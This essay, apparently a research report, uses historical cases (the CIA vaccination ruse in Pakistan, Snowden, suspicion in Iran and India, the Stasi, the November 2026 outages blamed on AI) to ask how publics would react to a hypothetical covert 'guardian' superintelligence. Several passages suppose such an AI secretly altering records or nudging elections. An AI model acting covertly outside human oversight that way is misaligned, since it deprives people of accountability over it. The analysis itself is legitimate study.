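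The share of children with a first dose of polio vaccine fell by 5.8 percentage points, against an average of 42%, for each extra standard deviation (a common measure of spread) in a district's Islamist support. The share fell by 5.4 points for both the measles vaccine and the DPT vaccine, which protects against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus. Relative to the averages, these declines were 12% to 20%. Between districts near the bottom and near the top of the range of Islamist support, the relative decline was 23% to 39%.

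Vaccination rates fell most where Islamist parties were strongest. In the quarter of districts where those parties were weakest, vaccination patterns looked much the same before and after the disclosure. In districts with high support for Islamist parties, polio and DPT vaccination rates fell about three percentage points more for girls than for boys. This fits the rumour about sterilisation, which often concerned girls in particular.

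Polio itself seems to have increased. Each additional standard deviation of Islamist support was associated with about 0.8 additional cases per district per year, nearly doubling the average. This estimate is rougher because it relies on annual counts, and the 2011 count includes the months before the disclosure.

Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann conclude that most of the fall came from parents who no longer wanted the vaccines, rather than from vaccines becoming harder to get. The number and size of vaccination drives changed no differently in high-support districts than in others. The Taliban's campaign of killing vaccinators began in July 2012, after nearly all the children in the study had been born. The amount of local fighting involving the Taliban did not explain the results either.

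The study could not fully separate the effect of the news from the effect of the Taliban's use of it. Vaccination fell more in districts where fewer people followed or trusted mainstream media, which reported the ruse but generally supported vaccines. If the facts alone had been enough to cause the fall, it should have been largest in the best-informed districts. The survey of media habits dates from 2013, after the disclosure, so this evidence is only suggestive, but the ruse seems to have done most damage where someone was ready to tell people what it meant.

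### Why distrust reached other vaccines

The CIA's team had used hepatitis B vaccine, which was safe as far as anyone knows. Parents nevertheless avoided vaccines against other diseases. They also became less likely to consult formal medical workers when a child was ill, and more likely to use a traditional birth attendant.

This is partly because the same health workers deliver different vaccines. In Pakistan they go from house to house, and a parent who suspects a health worker of spying has a reason to refuse any vaccine she offers. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann argue that once parents distrust medical workers, they naturally question the products those workers recommend. This makes it hard to tell distrust of the vaccinator from distrust of the vaccine.

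The disclosure also made the accusers look better informed. Suppose a parent thinks there is a 10% chance that a local cleric has reliable information about foreign plots. If he does, 90% of his accusations are true, and if he doesn't, 5% are. The parent should give any one accusation about a 14% chance of being true:

0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135

Now the cleric's claim that spies are using a vaccination campaign turns out to be true. The chance that he is reliable rises to 0.09 / 0.135, or 67%. His separate claim that the polio vaccine causes sterility then becomes much more believable:

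0.67 × 0.9 + 0.33 × 0.05 ≈ 0.62

The parent has learned nothing about the polio vaccine, yet her estimate has risen from 14% to 62%. These numbers are invented, but Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann think something similar happened. The ruse confirmed at most the rumours about espionage, but they think it probably made the Taliban's other claims more credible too.

She would be wrong to forget how many accusations the cleric had made. If an unreliable cleric makes 20 accusations, each with a 5% chance of being true, there is a 64% chance that at least one is true. If one turns out to be true and the other 19 false, she should trust him less than she did at the start.

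With an acknowledged guardian, she could not make this correction. Leaks would occasionally confirm an accusation, but nobody could disprove one, because even when the guardian had not caused a collapse, nobody could rule it out. Even someone who accused it at random would eventually have some accusations confirmed and none disproved.

Medical abuses elsewhere have had similar effects. In the Tuskegee study, American researchers withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis to follow the disease. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann cite Marcella Alsan and Marianne Wanamaker, who found that Black men living near Tuskegee used formal medicine less after the study was disclosed. They also cite Sara Lowes and Eduardo Montero, who found that French colonial campaigns against sleeping sickness in Central Africa harmed health outcomes there in the long run.

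In Pakistan, the effect began to fade sooner. Vaccination rates fell less among children born after mid-2012 than among those born in the year after the disclosure. By then vaccinators were working with religious leaders and carrying books and videos in which religious authorities declared the vaccines safe and permissible. This may explain the improvement, though Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann did not test it directly. The White House also announced that the CIA had promised not to use vaccination programmes as cover again.

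### What changed after Snowden

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency (NSA), gave journalists documents showing, among other things, that the agency was collecting the phone records of millions of Americans. People already knew that the NSA existed and spied, so this case is closer to a leak about a guardian people know exists than the exposure of an unknown power would be.

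Opinion of the surveillance worsened gradually. In July 2013, Pew Research Center found that 50% of Americans approved of the government's collection of phone and internet data to fight terrorism, and 44% disapproved. By January 2014, 40% approved and 53% disapproved.

Trust in the federal government changed less clearly. The share who trusted it to do what is right always or most of the time was 26% in January 2013, 19% in October and 24% the following February. The October poll took place during a partial government shutdown over a budget dispute, which probably explains the dip better than Snowden's disclosures do. Trust was also already so low that it had little room to fall.

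Many people suspected the government of doing more than it had admitted. Officials said the phone programme collected only details such as numbers and times, but in the July poll, 63% thought the government was also collecting the content of calls or emails, and 70% thought it used the data for purposes other than investigating terrorism. Some of this suspicion was correct, since another programme Snowden revealed did collect the content of messages, though its official targets were foreigners abroad.

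In the same poll, 27% of respondents, equivalent to roughly 65 million adults, thought the government had listened to their own calls or read their own emails. Nobody outside the agency knows the true figure, and software might have scanned some messages that no person read. But many of these people probably overestimated how much attention they had received, as some of Church's correspondents did. Without an earlier poll that asked the same question, we also can't tell how many already believed this before June 2013.

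Later surveys give little sign that the disclosures made Americans more conspiracy-minded. *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?* (Uscinski, Enders and colleagues, 2022) tracked a general measure of conspiracy thinking in eight surveys from October 2012 to May 2021. Respondents rated their agreement with four statements, including one that plots "hatched in secret places" control much of our lives. The average, on a scale from 1 to 5, rose by 0.17 between 2012 and 2016, but by 2018 it was slightly below its 2012 level.

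The Snowden disclosures came during the rise, but so did most of the 2016 presidential campaign, and the surveys were not designed to separate their effects. If the disclosures raised general suspicion, the effect was small and did not last.

### Suspicion has not grown overall

Uscinski and colleagues also repeated old poll questions about 37 conspiracy theories, not counting those on COVID-19 and QAnon, which they examined separately. Belief rose significantly for six, fell for 15 and did not change significantly for 16. In six European countries, they made 35 comparisons between 2016 and 2018 and found only one significant increase.

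Some of the 37 questions are about theories with an obvious precedent in a proven programme. If a precedent made a theory steadily more believable, belief in these theories should have grown.

| Theory | Proven precedent | First poll | 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than one person was responsible for killing President Kennedy | CIA plots to kill Castro | 50% (1966) | 56% |
| Martin Luther King's assassination was part of a larger conspiracy | The FBI's campaign against King | 59% (1981) | 33% |
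| AIDS is a systematic destruction of minorities | The Tuskegee study | 16% (1995) | 15% |
| Media or government add mind-controlling technology to television signals | MKUltra | 15% (2013) | 17% |
| The government has assassinated counterculture entertainers such as John Lennon | CIA assassination plots | 12% (2013) | 20% |

King's case is the most surprising because the FBI's campaign against him is among the best documented American abuses. By 2021, the share of people who suspected a conspiracy in his death had fallen by 26 points. Many respondents that year were too young to remember it. Uscinski and colleagues found that belief tended to fall more when the gap between two polls was longer.

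Belief in a Kennedy conspiracy rose a lot after 1966 and later fell most of the way back. Gresham College's *Making Sense of Conspiracy Theories* reports that three quarters of Americans thought there had been a conspiracy in the 1990s. The disclosures of the 1970s may have contributed to the rise, but so may films, books and later investigations.

These trends do not refute Olmsted. Except for the Kennedy question, every question in the table was first asked after the Church Committee had reported, so the starting figures would already include any jump it caused. The general measure goes back only to 2012. Uscinski and colleagues also exclude theories that the appropriate experts have judged likely to be true, so their figures leave out belief in the FBI's proven conspiracy against King.

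The UC Davis article in which Olmsted answers questions also notes that there is little evidence that belief has increased on average, partly because researchers rarely studied the subject before 2010. Her historical argument requires only that people changed whom they suspected. Americans who once accused Catholics or Freemasons could have begun to accuse the government without becoming more suspicious overall.

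The wording of the accusation seems to matter too. In 2006 more than half of Americans aged 18 to 29 said the Bush administration had either planned the attacks of 11 September or deliberately let them happen, according to UC Davis. When Uscinski and colleagues asked adults of all ages only whether officials had planned the attacks, 19% agreed in 2021, the same as in 2011. The polls differ in date and age group, so the gap may have several causes. But more people might plausibly believe that officials let the attacks happen, because that requires less of the conspirators than planning them. A guardian would be accused of letting disasters happen after nearly every one.

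### How far does suspicion spread?

The evidence suggests that when a secret operation is exposed, suspicion spreads beyond the agency responsible to institutions that share the operation's staff, methods or apparent purpose, especially if a group with an interest in spreading it makes the connection for people. In Pakistan, some parents did not just distrust the CIA but stopped vaccinating their children. Suspicion did not spread to everything, though, as the general measure showed no lasting rise after 2013.

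Surveys about which groups Americans suspect loosely fit this pattern. Uscinski and colleagues asked which of nine groups were likely to "work in secret against the rest of us". Between 2012 and 2020, the share who named the government rose on average, while the shares who named corporations, international organisations and labour unions fell. The average number of groups each person named rose only from 2.56 to 2.70, which was not statistically significant. Suspicion of foreign countries and both political parties also rose, so the Snowden disclosures are at most one of several causes.

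This is less reassuring for a guardian than for a secret service. The CIA's ruse damaged trust in vaccinators because it had used them. A guardian might work through hospitals, power stations, banks or bridge inspectors, and because people would not know which, they could connect almost any institution with it. If people learned that it had once altered a hospital's records to stop an attack, patients elsewhere would have reason to doubt their own records.

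The guardian could limit this by promising to leave certain institutions alone, as the CIA did with vaccination, but people would have to believe the promise.

A guardian might also draw suspicion away from others. Someone who blames it for a financial crash may have less reason to blame a supposed conspiracy of Jewish bankers. The change of target that Olmsted describes makes this plausible, but it does not show that minorities became safer as suspicion of the government grew.

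All these programmes came to light against the wishes of the agencies that ran them, and many had harmed people. Part of the public reaction was anger at having been deceived. When COINTELPRO was exposed, Americans learned that their government had been attacking lawful political movements. A guardian that announced itself would avoid the shock of discovery, and if it was benevolent, there might be less abuse to discover.

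A guardian's good intentions might not protect it, though. The Pakistan operation aimed to find a man responsible for thousands of deaths, and there is no evidence that the vaccine itself harmed anyone. The damage came from using a trusted service for a hidden purpose, and a benevolent guardian might do that often. People would know from its announcement that it had secrets, but not which doctors or engineers it had worked through, so exposing a single operation could still shock them.

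## What happened where people lived with a power known to act in secret?

Britain, Russia and later the United States interfered secretly in Iran, and Iranians of every political persuasion came to suspect foreign interference in events that no foreigner had caused. Indians developed a milder version of the same suspicion, and East Germans learned to distrust each other. All three cases resemble life under an acknowledged guardian, except that these powers served their own interests, so people had reasons to fear them that might not apply to a guardian.

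### The British hand in Iran

For much of the twentieth century, many Iranians believed that Britain had directed every major event in their country since the early 1800s. Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Conspiracy Theories* reports that the belief was most popular among ruling- and middle-class people born before the Second World War. They thought the British were cunning enough to cut off an enemy's head with cotton. They attributed assassinations, election results, cabinet appointments and even famines to British scheming.

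In July 1924, rumours of a miraculous fountain in Tehran attracted thousands of people, and the episode ended in the murder of the American consul, Robert Imbrie. Many Iranians decided that the British had arranged it to frighten away an American oil company seeking concessions in the north. Britain did have a motive to keep competitors out, but a motive alone is weak evidence against a power with interests everywhere, because such a power has a motive for almost anything.

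Some accusations against Britain conflicted. It had supposedly founded the theological seminary at Qom to hold back communism, but was also supposedly behind the government's attempts to suppress the seminary. People even suspected politicians who openly fought British influence of secretly working for Britain. They said these men had put their horses' shoes on backwards so that the tracks would lead away from their real masters.

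This last idea contains a mistake in reasoning that people could easily repeat with a guardian. Suppose an Iranian thinks that 30% of politicians are British agents and that half of all politicians are friendly to Britain. If he thinks 45% of the friendly ones are agents, he must think that only 15% of the hostile ones are:

0.5 × 45% + 0.5 × 15% = 30%

Someone who suspects a politician can't treat both friendliness and hostility as further grounds for suspicion. By the same rule, anyone who counts disasters against a guardian must count quiet years in its favour.

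The diplomat Khan-Malek Sasani gave readers a test for identifying British agents. He claimed that any family that had held high office without interruption for a hundred years was in Britain's service. By this test, a family that had simply been rich and careful would be counted as British agents. Sasani also saw British plots in the nineteenth century, when Russia was usually the stronger foreign power in Iran. He concluded that Britain had planned the killing of the Russian envoy Alexander Griboedov by a mob in Tehran in 1829 to give Russia a reason to seize territory.

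A guardian's announcement could also lead people to reinterpret the past in this way. The guardian could not have caused a disaster that happened before it was built, but people might doubt that it had given the true date.

### What the suspicion was based on

The historian Ervand Abrahamian argues in *The Paranoid Style in Iranian Politics* (2009), an excerpt from a book first published in 1993, that Iranians had learned their suspicion from experience. He rejects the explanation that nineteenth-century travellers and twentieth-century diplomats often gave, which was that it came from the Iranian character. By the late nineteenth century, the shahs could not name their own successors without the approval of the Russian and British representatives. In 1907 the two empires divided the country into zones of influence.

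Foreigners also had a part in all three of Iran's military coups. In 1908 Russian officers led the brigade that bombarded the new parliament. In 1921 British officers helped Colonel Reza Khan overthrow the government, and he later founded the Pahlavi dynasty. In 1953 the CIA and Britain's MI6 financed army officers to remove the prime minister, Mohammad Mosaddeq, who had nationalised the British-owned oil industry.

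The timing supports Abrahamian. Encyclopaedia Iranica notes that such theories seem to have been absent in the nineteenth century and to have spread in the first quarter of the twentieth, as the state weakened and foreign intervention grew. It also suggests older cultural causes, such as a pre-Islamic view of history as a struggle between good and evil. Those beliefs were centuries old, so they can't easily explain why the suspicion appeared when it did, although they may have helped it spread. Imported ideas are a more serious rival explanation, because students came home from France and Germany with theories about British plots, and Britain's enemies spread propaganda against it in the same decades.

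The 1953 coup in Iran would have confused even a careful observer. Robin Zaehner, who soon afterwards became a professor of Eastern religions at Oxford, worked for MI6 in Tehran, cultivating newspaper editors, tribal chiefs, army officers and Mosaddeq's associates. According to Abrahamian, while the British and American services were plotting the coup, they also spread a false rumour that communists planned to kill Mosaddeq and blame the British.

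Historians still disagree about how much the foreigners accomplished. *The Shah, the Cold War, and the Islamists* (Orton, 2019) describes the historian Abbas Milani's view that British and American intelligence played only a marginal role, and that Mosaddeq caused his own fall by dissolving parliament and refusing to step down when the shah dismissed him. Proof that a secret power was involved therefore does not show that it decided the outcome. If a guardian admitted that it had nudged an election, people could argue for decades about whether the nudge had changed the result.

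Official secrecy about the 1953 coup in Iran prolonged the argument over it but kept little from Iranians. Byrne (2013), in *CIA Confirms Role in 1953 Iran Coup*, introduces declassified documents in which the CIA states that it planned the coup and helped carry it out. Iranian bookshops had already been selling a Persian translation of the agency's leaked internal history for more than ten years. CIA staff had destroyed most of the agency's files on the coup in the early 1960s, and in 1978 British officials tried to keep "very embarrassing" information about their own part out of the official American history. The National Security Archive's *CIA admits 1953 Iranian coup it backed was undemocratic* reports that much of the official history was still classified in 2023.

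### My Uncle Napoleon

Iraj Pezeshkzad's comic novel *My Uncle Napoleon* (1973) made fun of the belief that Britain was secretly behind events in Iran. Its hero, a retired junior gendarmerie officer, once helped subdue some bandits in the mountains. In his retelling, the bandits become British agents, and he becomes a second Napoleon on whom Britain must one day take revenge. According to Encyclopaedia Iranica's *Dāʿī Jān Nāpelʾon*, his brother-in-law encourages these fantasies out of spite.

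Then the Allies occupy Iran in 1941, and British forces really do arrest prominent Iranians whom they suspect of siding with Germany. The uncle comes to suspect his own devoted servant. His relatives try to calm him by having a neighbour pose as a British representative and reconcile with him, but this fails. They decide that he will be satisfied only if his fears are confirmed, so they hire a man to dress in British uniform and arrest him. He surrenders his sword with a flourish and dies.

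Public Books' *B-Sides* remarks that the uncle has a point, because Britain had exploited Iran's resources and manipulated its monarchy. But he wrongly assumes that Britain is interested in him personally. This mistake would be harder to recognise under a guardian superintelligence. An empire has a limited number of officials and is unlikely to assign any to a retired gendarme, whereas a superintelligence might be able to attend to everyone.

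Publishers had reprinted the novel eleven times by 1978, and national television had turned it into a series. The Islamic Republic banned both in 1980. Iranians who laughed at the uncle could evidently see that blaming Britain for everything was absurd, and Pezeshkzad claims as much in an afterword quoted in The Mookse and the Gripes' *Iraj Pezeshkzad My Uncle Napoleon* (2015). He adds that only mullahs attacked the book, and they said he had written it under orders.

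Abrahamian is less encouraging. He thinks Iranians ridiculed each other's conspiracy theories rather than the habit of believing in conspiracies. Both men generalise about a whole society from what they read and heard, and neither offers survey figures. The sources on Iran are mostly memoirs, polemics and political speeches. They show that the suspicion was common among people who wrote about politics, but they are a poor guide to how often ordinary people blamed Britain for misfortunes such as a bad harvest.

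### Did the public or its rulers spread the blame?

Iran's rulers seem to have believed in the suspicions about Britain themselves, though some of the suspicion might have been propaganda, since rulers have a reason to blame a foreign power for their own failures. Reza Shah, as Reza Khan became, suspected even his own son of being a British agent. The son, Mohammad Reza Shah, whose throne the British had helped to save, thought they were behind almost every international incident, according to the diary of his court minister. He had little to gain by pretending in private conversation. He also thought that Mosaddeq was a British agent, and told the British ambassador that the words "Made in England" were written under Ayatollah Khomeini's beard.

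Some Iranian politicians encouraged the belief in foreign control because it made them look important. In the early twentieth century, notables hinted that they knew what the foreign embassies really wanted, which helped them overcome rivals and mislead timid compatriots. After 1953, men who hoped to become prime minister promoted themselves to American diplomats because they imagined that the United States made the appointment. The belief gave foreigners influence they might not otherwise have had. Under an acknowledged guardian, officials could gain power by hinting that they had its approval, and the guardian could not contradict each of them without revealing what it did approve.

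Abrahamian describes how the suspicion led political activists to treat competition as treason and tolerance as weakness. If foreign plotters were everywhere, a rival was probably working for one of them. Coalitions were hard to form and broke up quickly. Leaders could expel dissenters as foreign agents, and governments could jail or shoot opponents as spies instead of negotiating with them.

The worst case came in 1981. In June the Mojahedin, an armed opposition group, tried to overthrow the Islamic Republic. Khomeini announced that the CIA was planning to repeat the coup of 1953 and that the whole opposition was involved. In six weeks the government shot more than a thousand prisoners, some of them apolitical teenage girls arrested because of where they happened to be. Abrahamian argues that the paranoid style "paved the way" for the executions. A new government facing an armed revolt might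 have killed many people anyway, as others have, but because people remembered a real plot, it could accuse almost anyone of joining a new one.

Iran's leaders still used the accusation in 2026. *Iran’s supreme leader acknowledges thousands were killed in protests* (Humayun, 2026) reports that Ayatollah Ali Khamenei blamed President Trump for the deaths. Witnesses and human rights groups described government forces firing on the protesters from rooftops. Trump had publicly encouraged the protests and said that help was on its way, so Khamenei could combine a false account of the killings with a true statement about American policy. Mehr News Agency's *10 lies Western media is telling you about the unrest in Iran*, which defends the government's position, likewise cites a social media post from Israel's intelligence service claiming to have agents on the ground.

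*Iran's Addiction to Conspiracy*, by an Iranian writer in The Middle East Uncovered, says that most Iranians rolled their eyes at Khamenei's claim, but it also describes opponents of the government accusing each other of working for America, Britain or Israel. People can apparently reject a ruler's accusation and still keep making similar accusations themselves.

A professor at Tehran University quoted by Dawn blames the habit on a lack of press freedom and secretive decision-making at home, as well as on history. If he is right, foreign intervention explains only part of it, because Iranians could not observe their own government either. A guardian in a country with open courts and a free press might then attract less suspicion.

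### India's foreign hand

The role of politicians in promoting the blame is easier to see in India. The historian Paul McGarr's *Spying in South Asia* (2024) describes how the CIA became a regular subject of Indian politics after 1967, when the American magazine *Ramparts* and other publications revealed that the agency had secretly funded student, cultural and educational organisations, some of which worked in India. Indians had reason to wonder which other foreign-funded bodies were fronts.

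Indian Prime Minister Indira Gandhi and her allies often warned of a "foreign hand" behind unrest and opposition. Her fear may have been partly sincere. The CIA had worked against Salvador Allende's government in Chile, and after soldiers overthrew him in 1973 she worried that something similar could happen to her. But the accusation was also useful. From 1975 to 1977 her government ruled under a state of emergency, jailed political opponents and censored the press, and it presented the country as threatened by enemies at home and abroad. The opposition politician Piloo Mody had already mocked such talk by wearing a badge to parliament that said "I am a CIA agent".

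In a 1978 memoir, Daniel Patrick Moynihan, a former American ambassador to India, wrote that the CIA had twice given money to the Congress party to help it fight communists in state elections, and once to Gandhi herself when she was a party official. She denied it. That same year, Indians learned that American intelligence had operated secretly in their country with their own government's cooperation. In 1965 the two countries' intelligence services had tried to put a nuclear-powered device on the mountain Nanda Devi to monitor Chinese weapons tests, and had lost it.

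Indian voters removed Indira Gandhi from office in 1977. They had other grievances, including a campaign of forced sterilisation, so the result doesn't show how many of them believed in the foreign hand. But the accusation was not enough to save the politician who used it most. Voters could likewise hold a government responsible for its own failures even if it blamed a guardian, provided they could still vote.

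### East Germany's informers

The agents of East Germany's Ministry for State Security, or Stasi, were people's neighbours and colleagues. By 1989 the ministry had about 91,000 full-time employees and well over 150,000 unofficial informers in a country of some 16 million. People knew there were informers, but few could say who they were.

From the 1970s the Stasi increasingly used a form of covert harassment called *Zersetzung* ("decomposition" or "corrosion"). Arrests of dissidents attracted criticism abroad, so officers tried to ruin dissidents' lives without visible state involvement. A 1976 directive listed methods such as spreading damaging rumours, arranging failures at work and creating distrust within groups. Some victims later described intruders entering their homes and moving things around. A dissident whose career stalled and whose friends stopped calling might have been a victim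 of the Stasi or might have had ordinary bad luck.

Even a victim who noticed a pattern usually could not tell whether the Stasi had caused any particular event. Suppose a man who normally has one puncture a year suddenly has four. He might reasonably infer that somebody caused about three of them, but he would not know which ones. If he told a doctor that the secret police were letting down his tyres, he would sound ill, which served the Stasi's purpose. If he blamed a guardian instead, nobody would think the claim absurd, but he would be no more able to check it.

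*The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (2021), by the economists Andreas Lichter, Max Löffler and Sebastian Siegloch, provides the best measurement of lasting harm. They tested whether people from counties with more informers per head were less trusting after German reunification. A simple comparison of counties could mislead, because the Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the state. The economists therefore used differences between the Stasi's district offices, some of which relied more heavily on informers across all the counties they oversaw. Two neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border could be much alike and still have different numbers of informers.

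Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch compared neighbouring counties in different districts, using only the differences in Stasi spying that came from the districts. They found that heavier spying lowered trust in other people and in institutions, even long after the Stasi had gone. It also lowered incomes, reduced self-employment and raised unemployment. These findings depend on the neighbouring counties not differing in other ways that matter, which is plausible but can't be proved, because district governments did more than run informers.

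People in every East German county knew that the Stasi existed, so the study can estimate the effect of having more informers nearby, but not what knowing about the Stasi did to the country as a whole. Its results suggest that a guardian that recruited citizens to report on each other would do lasting damage to trust. They are much weaker evidence about a guardian that watched people through satellites and used no informers.

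East Germans also eventually got something like an audit. Since 1992 people have been able to apply to read the files the Stasi kept on them. Some discovered that a friend had betrayed them, and the dissident Vera Wollenberger learned that her husband had been an informer. Others found that they had wrongly suspected someone for years. The files gave people reasons, which Iranians never had, to withdraw accusations as well as to make them. But they became available only after the state that produced them had collapsed. If no one could overrule a guardian, people could not count on its files becoming public that way.

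### Spy planes and flying saucers

American UFO reports are a less harmful case, in which secrecy led people to suspect the wrong actor. Gerald Haines, a historian at the US National Reconnaissance Office, describes the case in *CIA's Role in the Study of UFOs, 1947–90* (1997). In August 1955 the CIA began testing the U-2, a spy plane that flew above 60,000 feet, far higher than most people thought an aircraft could go. The early planes were silver and reflected the sun, so they could look like fiery objects to airline pilots flying below in twilight.

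The Air Force's UFO investigators could check reports against the U-2's flight records, but they couldn't tell the public what they found, so they blamed ice crystals and temperature inversions. Haines cites CIA officials' estimate that secret reconnaissance flights accounted for more than half of all UFO reports from the late 1950s through the 1960s. He thinks the false explanations added to later theories of a cover-up.

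That share is doubtful. The physicist Bruce Maccabee, who believed that some UFO reports deserved serious investigation, objected that the Air Force's records did not support it. The busiest year for reports was 1952, three years before the U-2 flew, and another surge followed the Sputnik launches in 1957. Many witnesses also described objects that were low, close or visible at night. The estimate comes from officials' recollections rather than a published count of matched cases. The secret planes probably caused some of the sightings, but Haines's account does not show that they created the belief in flying saucers.

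More recent accounts support that weaker claim. In 2024 the Pentagon office that investigates such sightings published a historical review that found no evidence of extraterrestrial technology and concluded that some witnesses had mistaken secret or unfamiliar aircraft for it. In 2025 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the military had sometimes deliberately encouraged the stories. In the 1980s, it said, an Air Force colonel gave faked photographs of flying saucers to the owner of a bar near the secret base Area 51 to distract attention from a new stealth fighter. Officials were therefore deceiving people about what was in the sky, as believers suspected, but they were hiding military aircraft.

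Announcing a guardian might prevent this error. People who saw something they couldn't explain would already know of a real suspect, so they would have less reason to invent one. But they might then attribute every odd light to the guardian.

### How many of the accusations were true?

Nobody has counted how often people who suspected a hidden power were right, and the result would depend on which events were included. In Iran, people who suspected foreign involvement were right about all three military coups that Abrahamian lists, but those who suspected it in food shortages or celebrities' heart attacks were probably wrong nearly every time. Much of the error came from assuming that foreign powers intervened in everything else as often as they did in coups. People who learned that a guardian had decided three elections might make the same mistake and assume it was also behind bridge collapses.

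Different Iranians believed that Britain, the United States, the Soviet Union, the oil companies or Israel was behind the 1979 revolution. If each theory names a sole mastermind, we know that at least four of the five are false, even without checking the archives. People could not check accusations against a guardian this way, because they would all accuse the same suspect and disagree only about its motives.

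The foreign powers were also far less capable than Iranians imagined. In 1950 the US State Department's main handbook on Iranian communism claimed that old Bolsheviks hiding in Russia secretly led the Tudeh party. Abrahamian points out that Stalin had killed these men some twenty years earlier. Such blunders are a reason to doubt that a secret power controls everything, but a superintelligence would probably make few of them.

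Researchers wrote about Iran's suspicion because it was so striking, so these cases may exaggerate the danger. Western countries have secret services too, and Abrahamian thinks that fears of plots there mostly stay on the political fringe and grow in times of crisis. A fairer test would measure suspicion in every country where a known power acted in secret, including those where few people took much notice.

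Studies of corruption come closer to this because they compare many countries without choosing them for their conspiracy theories. The psychologist Sinan Alper reported in 2023 that people in more corrupt countries believe more conspiracy theories on average. In 2024 Laurent Cordonier and Florian Cafiero found the same link across 26 Western and non-Western countries. One explanation is that corruption is a kind of conspiracy, in which officials secretly cooperate for private gain, so people who see a lot of it have good reason to think other plots are likely. But corrupt countries also tend to be poorer and to have weaker courts and a less free press, and any of these might make people more suspicious. The usual measures of corruption also rely partly on perceptions, so a suspicious public could make its country look more corrupt than it is.

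If the explanation is right, suspicion of a guardian would depend partly on how often people caught it acting against them. Iranians had repeatedly caught foreign powers doing this, and East Germans knew that nearly everything the Stasi did was against them. None of these countries shows how people would react to a secret power that had treated them well for fifty years.

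## Is AI already blamed for events it did not cause?

Yes, although no survey shows how many people do this. In November 2026, several large computer failures hit the United States within six days, and social media users quickly blamed AI. Others suspected hackers or thought officials were hiding something. The organisations involved traced the failures to software bugs, a bad installation and faulty updates. Some experts thought AI had contributed, but not in the way the people blaming it imagined.

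### Six days of failures

On Thursday 12 November, Microsoft 365 users around the world began having trouble with email and workplace tools, and full service took more than 24 hours to return. IBTimes UK's *Did AI Cause the Microsoft Outage or US Flight Groundings?* (2026) summarises Microsoft's preliminary report. The company's gateway servers, which route network traffic, had contained a defect since July, but it went unnoticed until a routine transfer of traffic from Microsoft's Teams meeting software increased the load. About 14% of server capacity was already out of action for an unrelated reason. As servers stopped responding, the system sent their traffic to the others, which then failed too.

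With 14% of capacity gone, each remaining server must handle about 1.16 times its usual traffic (1/0.86). At the worst point, more than 80% of the servers were unresponsive, so if traffic had not fallen, each of the rest would have faced more than five times its usual load. A system like this can collapse without anyone attacking it. Microsoft, whose AI assistant Copilot was among the services that failed, said that neither cyber activity nor AI agents had played a part.

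On Friday afternoon the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped departures across the country for nearly five hours. The fault reached 17 of the FAA's 22 regional control centres, but some radio and radar kept working, and about 3,500 aircraft already in the air landed safely. Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, not all because of the stoppage, according to the latest FAA count in Business Standard's *US aviation shutdown explained*. Totals above 18,000, such as the Reuters figure in Travel Noire's *FAA Reveals How A Technology Failure In Arkansas Grounded Flights Nationwide* (2026), cover three days.

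Texas Public Radio's *FAA head details causes behind November national ground stop* (2026) reports that Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, explained the cause to Congress on 1 December. In October a technician working for the contractor L3Harris had tried and failed to install a router at a remote site in Arkansas. He tried again on 13 November, not knowing that a fault in the main fibre-optic line was preventing the router from configuring itself. He forced the change through, which set off a flood of signals on a backup copper line. The network's old equipment received about 1,000 connection attempts every four to five seconds and became unstable.

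L3Harris emphasized a different problem, an incompatibility between two types of router, according to FedScoop's *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*. The company said it had asked the router's manufacturer for a software change, but the manufacturer said it had received no such request. The company and the transportation secretary also disagreed publicly about whether it had handed over its network logs. These disputes make the points both sides accept more believable. L3Harris had good reason to blame a hacker or a rogue AI if it could, but it blamed the routers. The day after the failure, Bedford had said there was "zero evidence of anything AI-related", and nothing in the later accounts contradicts him.

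On Monday 16 November, a software bug at the bank Chase delayed some customers' transactions, and United Airlines traced a problem with its departures to the FAA's ageing equipment. On Tuesday, a faulty internal update at Apple disrupted its shops, staff tools and consumer services. The same day, the classified network that the National Security Agency (NSA) uses for internal communication went down, according to The Straits Times' *Tech paranoia intensifies in US after outages roil public trust*. The columnist Al-Aqidi, in *America's outages expose a crisis of trust*, attributes the NSA failure to a software patch and adds that the agency said its critical operations continued.

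Chase said its problem had nothing to do with cybersecurity. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said the government had no evidence that the failures were related or that a malicious actor had caused any of them, and FBI officials told Congress much the same on 18 November. Microsoft and the FAA specifically denied that AI was involved, while most of the other statements were about hackers.

### A suspicious number of accidents

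Senator Josh Hawley doubted that the failures were unrelated. He told reporters that if they were a coincidence, they were "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world", according to The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* This overstates how rare such clusters are. Suppose failures of this size happen at random, once a week on average. The chance of five or more in a given week is then about 0.4%, so such a week should happen roughly every five years.

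The failures also became easier to notice as the week went on. A Hindustan Times editorial, *The Tech Panic and Government Credibility*, complained that the press was now raising alarm over glitches that would not have been news two weeks earlier. Few people would normally have heard that NSA staff could not log in.

Measurements of outages in the week of the Microsoft and FAA failures seem to conflict. TechRadar's *Yes, it's been the worst week of major outages for 13 years* (2026) bases its title on an analysis by the AI researcher Rohit Krishnan. But MeriTalk's *CISA Official* (2026) reports that Rob Karas, an official at the government's cybersecurity agency, compared that week's outages with those of the previous 52 weeks and found that they had risen only "a little bit".

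Both could be right if the number of failures was normal but a few were very large. Downdetector, a service that collects users' complaints, received 6.4 million complaints from the United States in the seven days to 17 November, four times the usual number, according to UA.News' *In the US, Downdetector recorded 6.4 million outage reports in a week*. A usual week would bring about 1.6 million. The Microsoft outage produced nearly 3.9 million, or about four fifths of the increase. People who felt that everything was breaking were mostly reacting to one very large failure and a day of grounded flights.

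### Hackers, AI and a cover-up

The best figures concern a suspected cyberattack. Rasmussen Reports' *Tech Troubles* describes a telephone and online survey of 1,050 likely voters on 18, 19 and 22 November, with a margin of error of three percentage points. Although officials had been denying an attack for days, 46% thought the problems were part of a coordinated cyberattack on American infrastructure, 28% thought they were a coincidence, and 26% were not sure.

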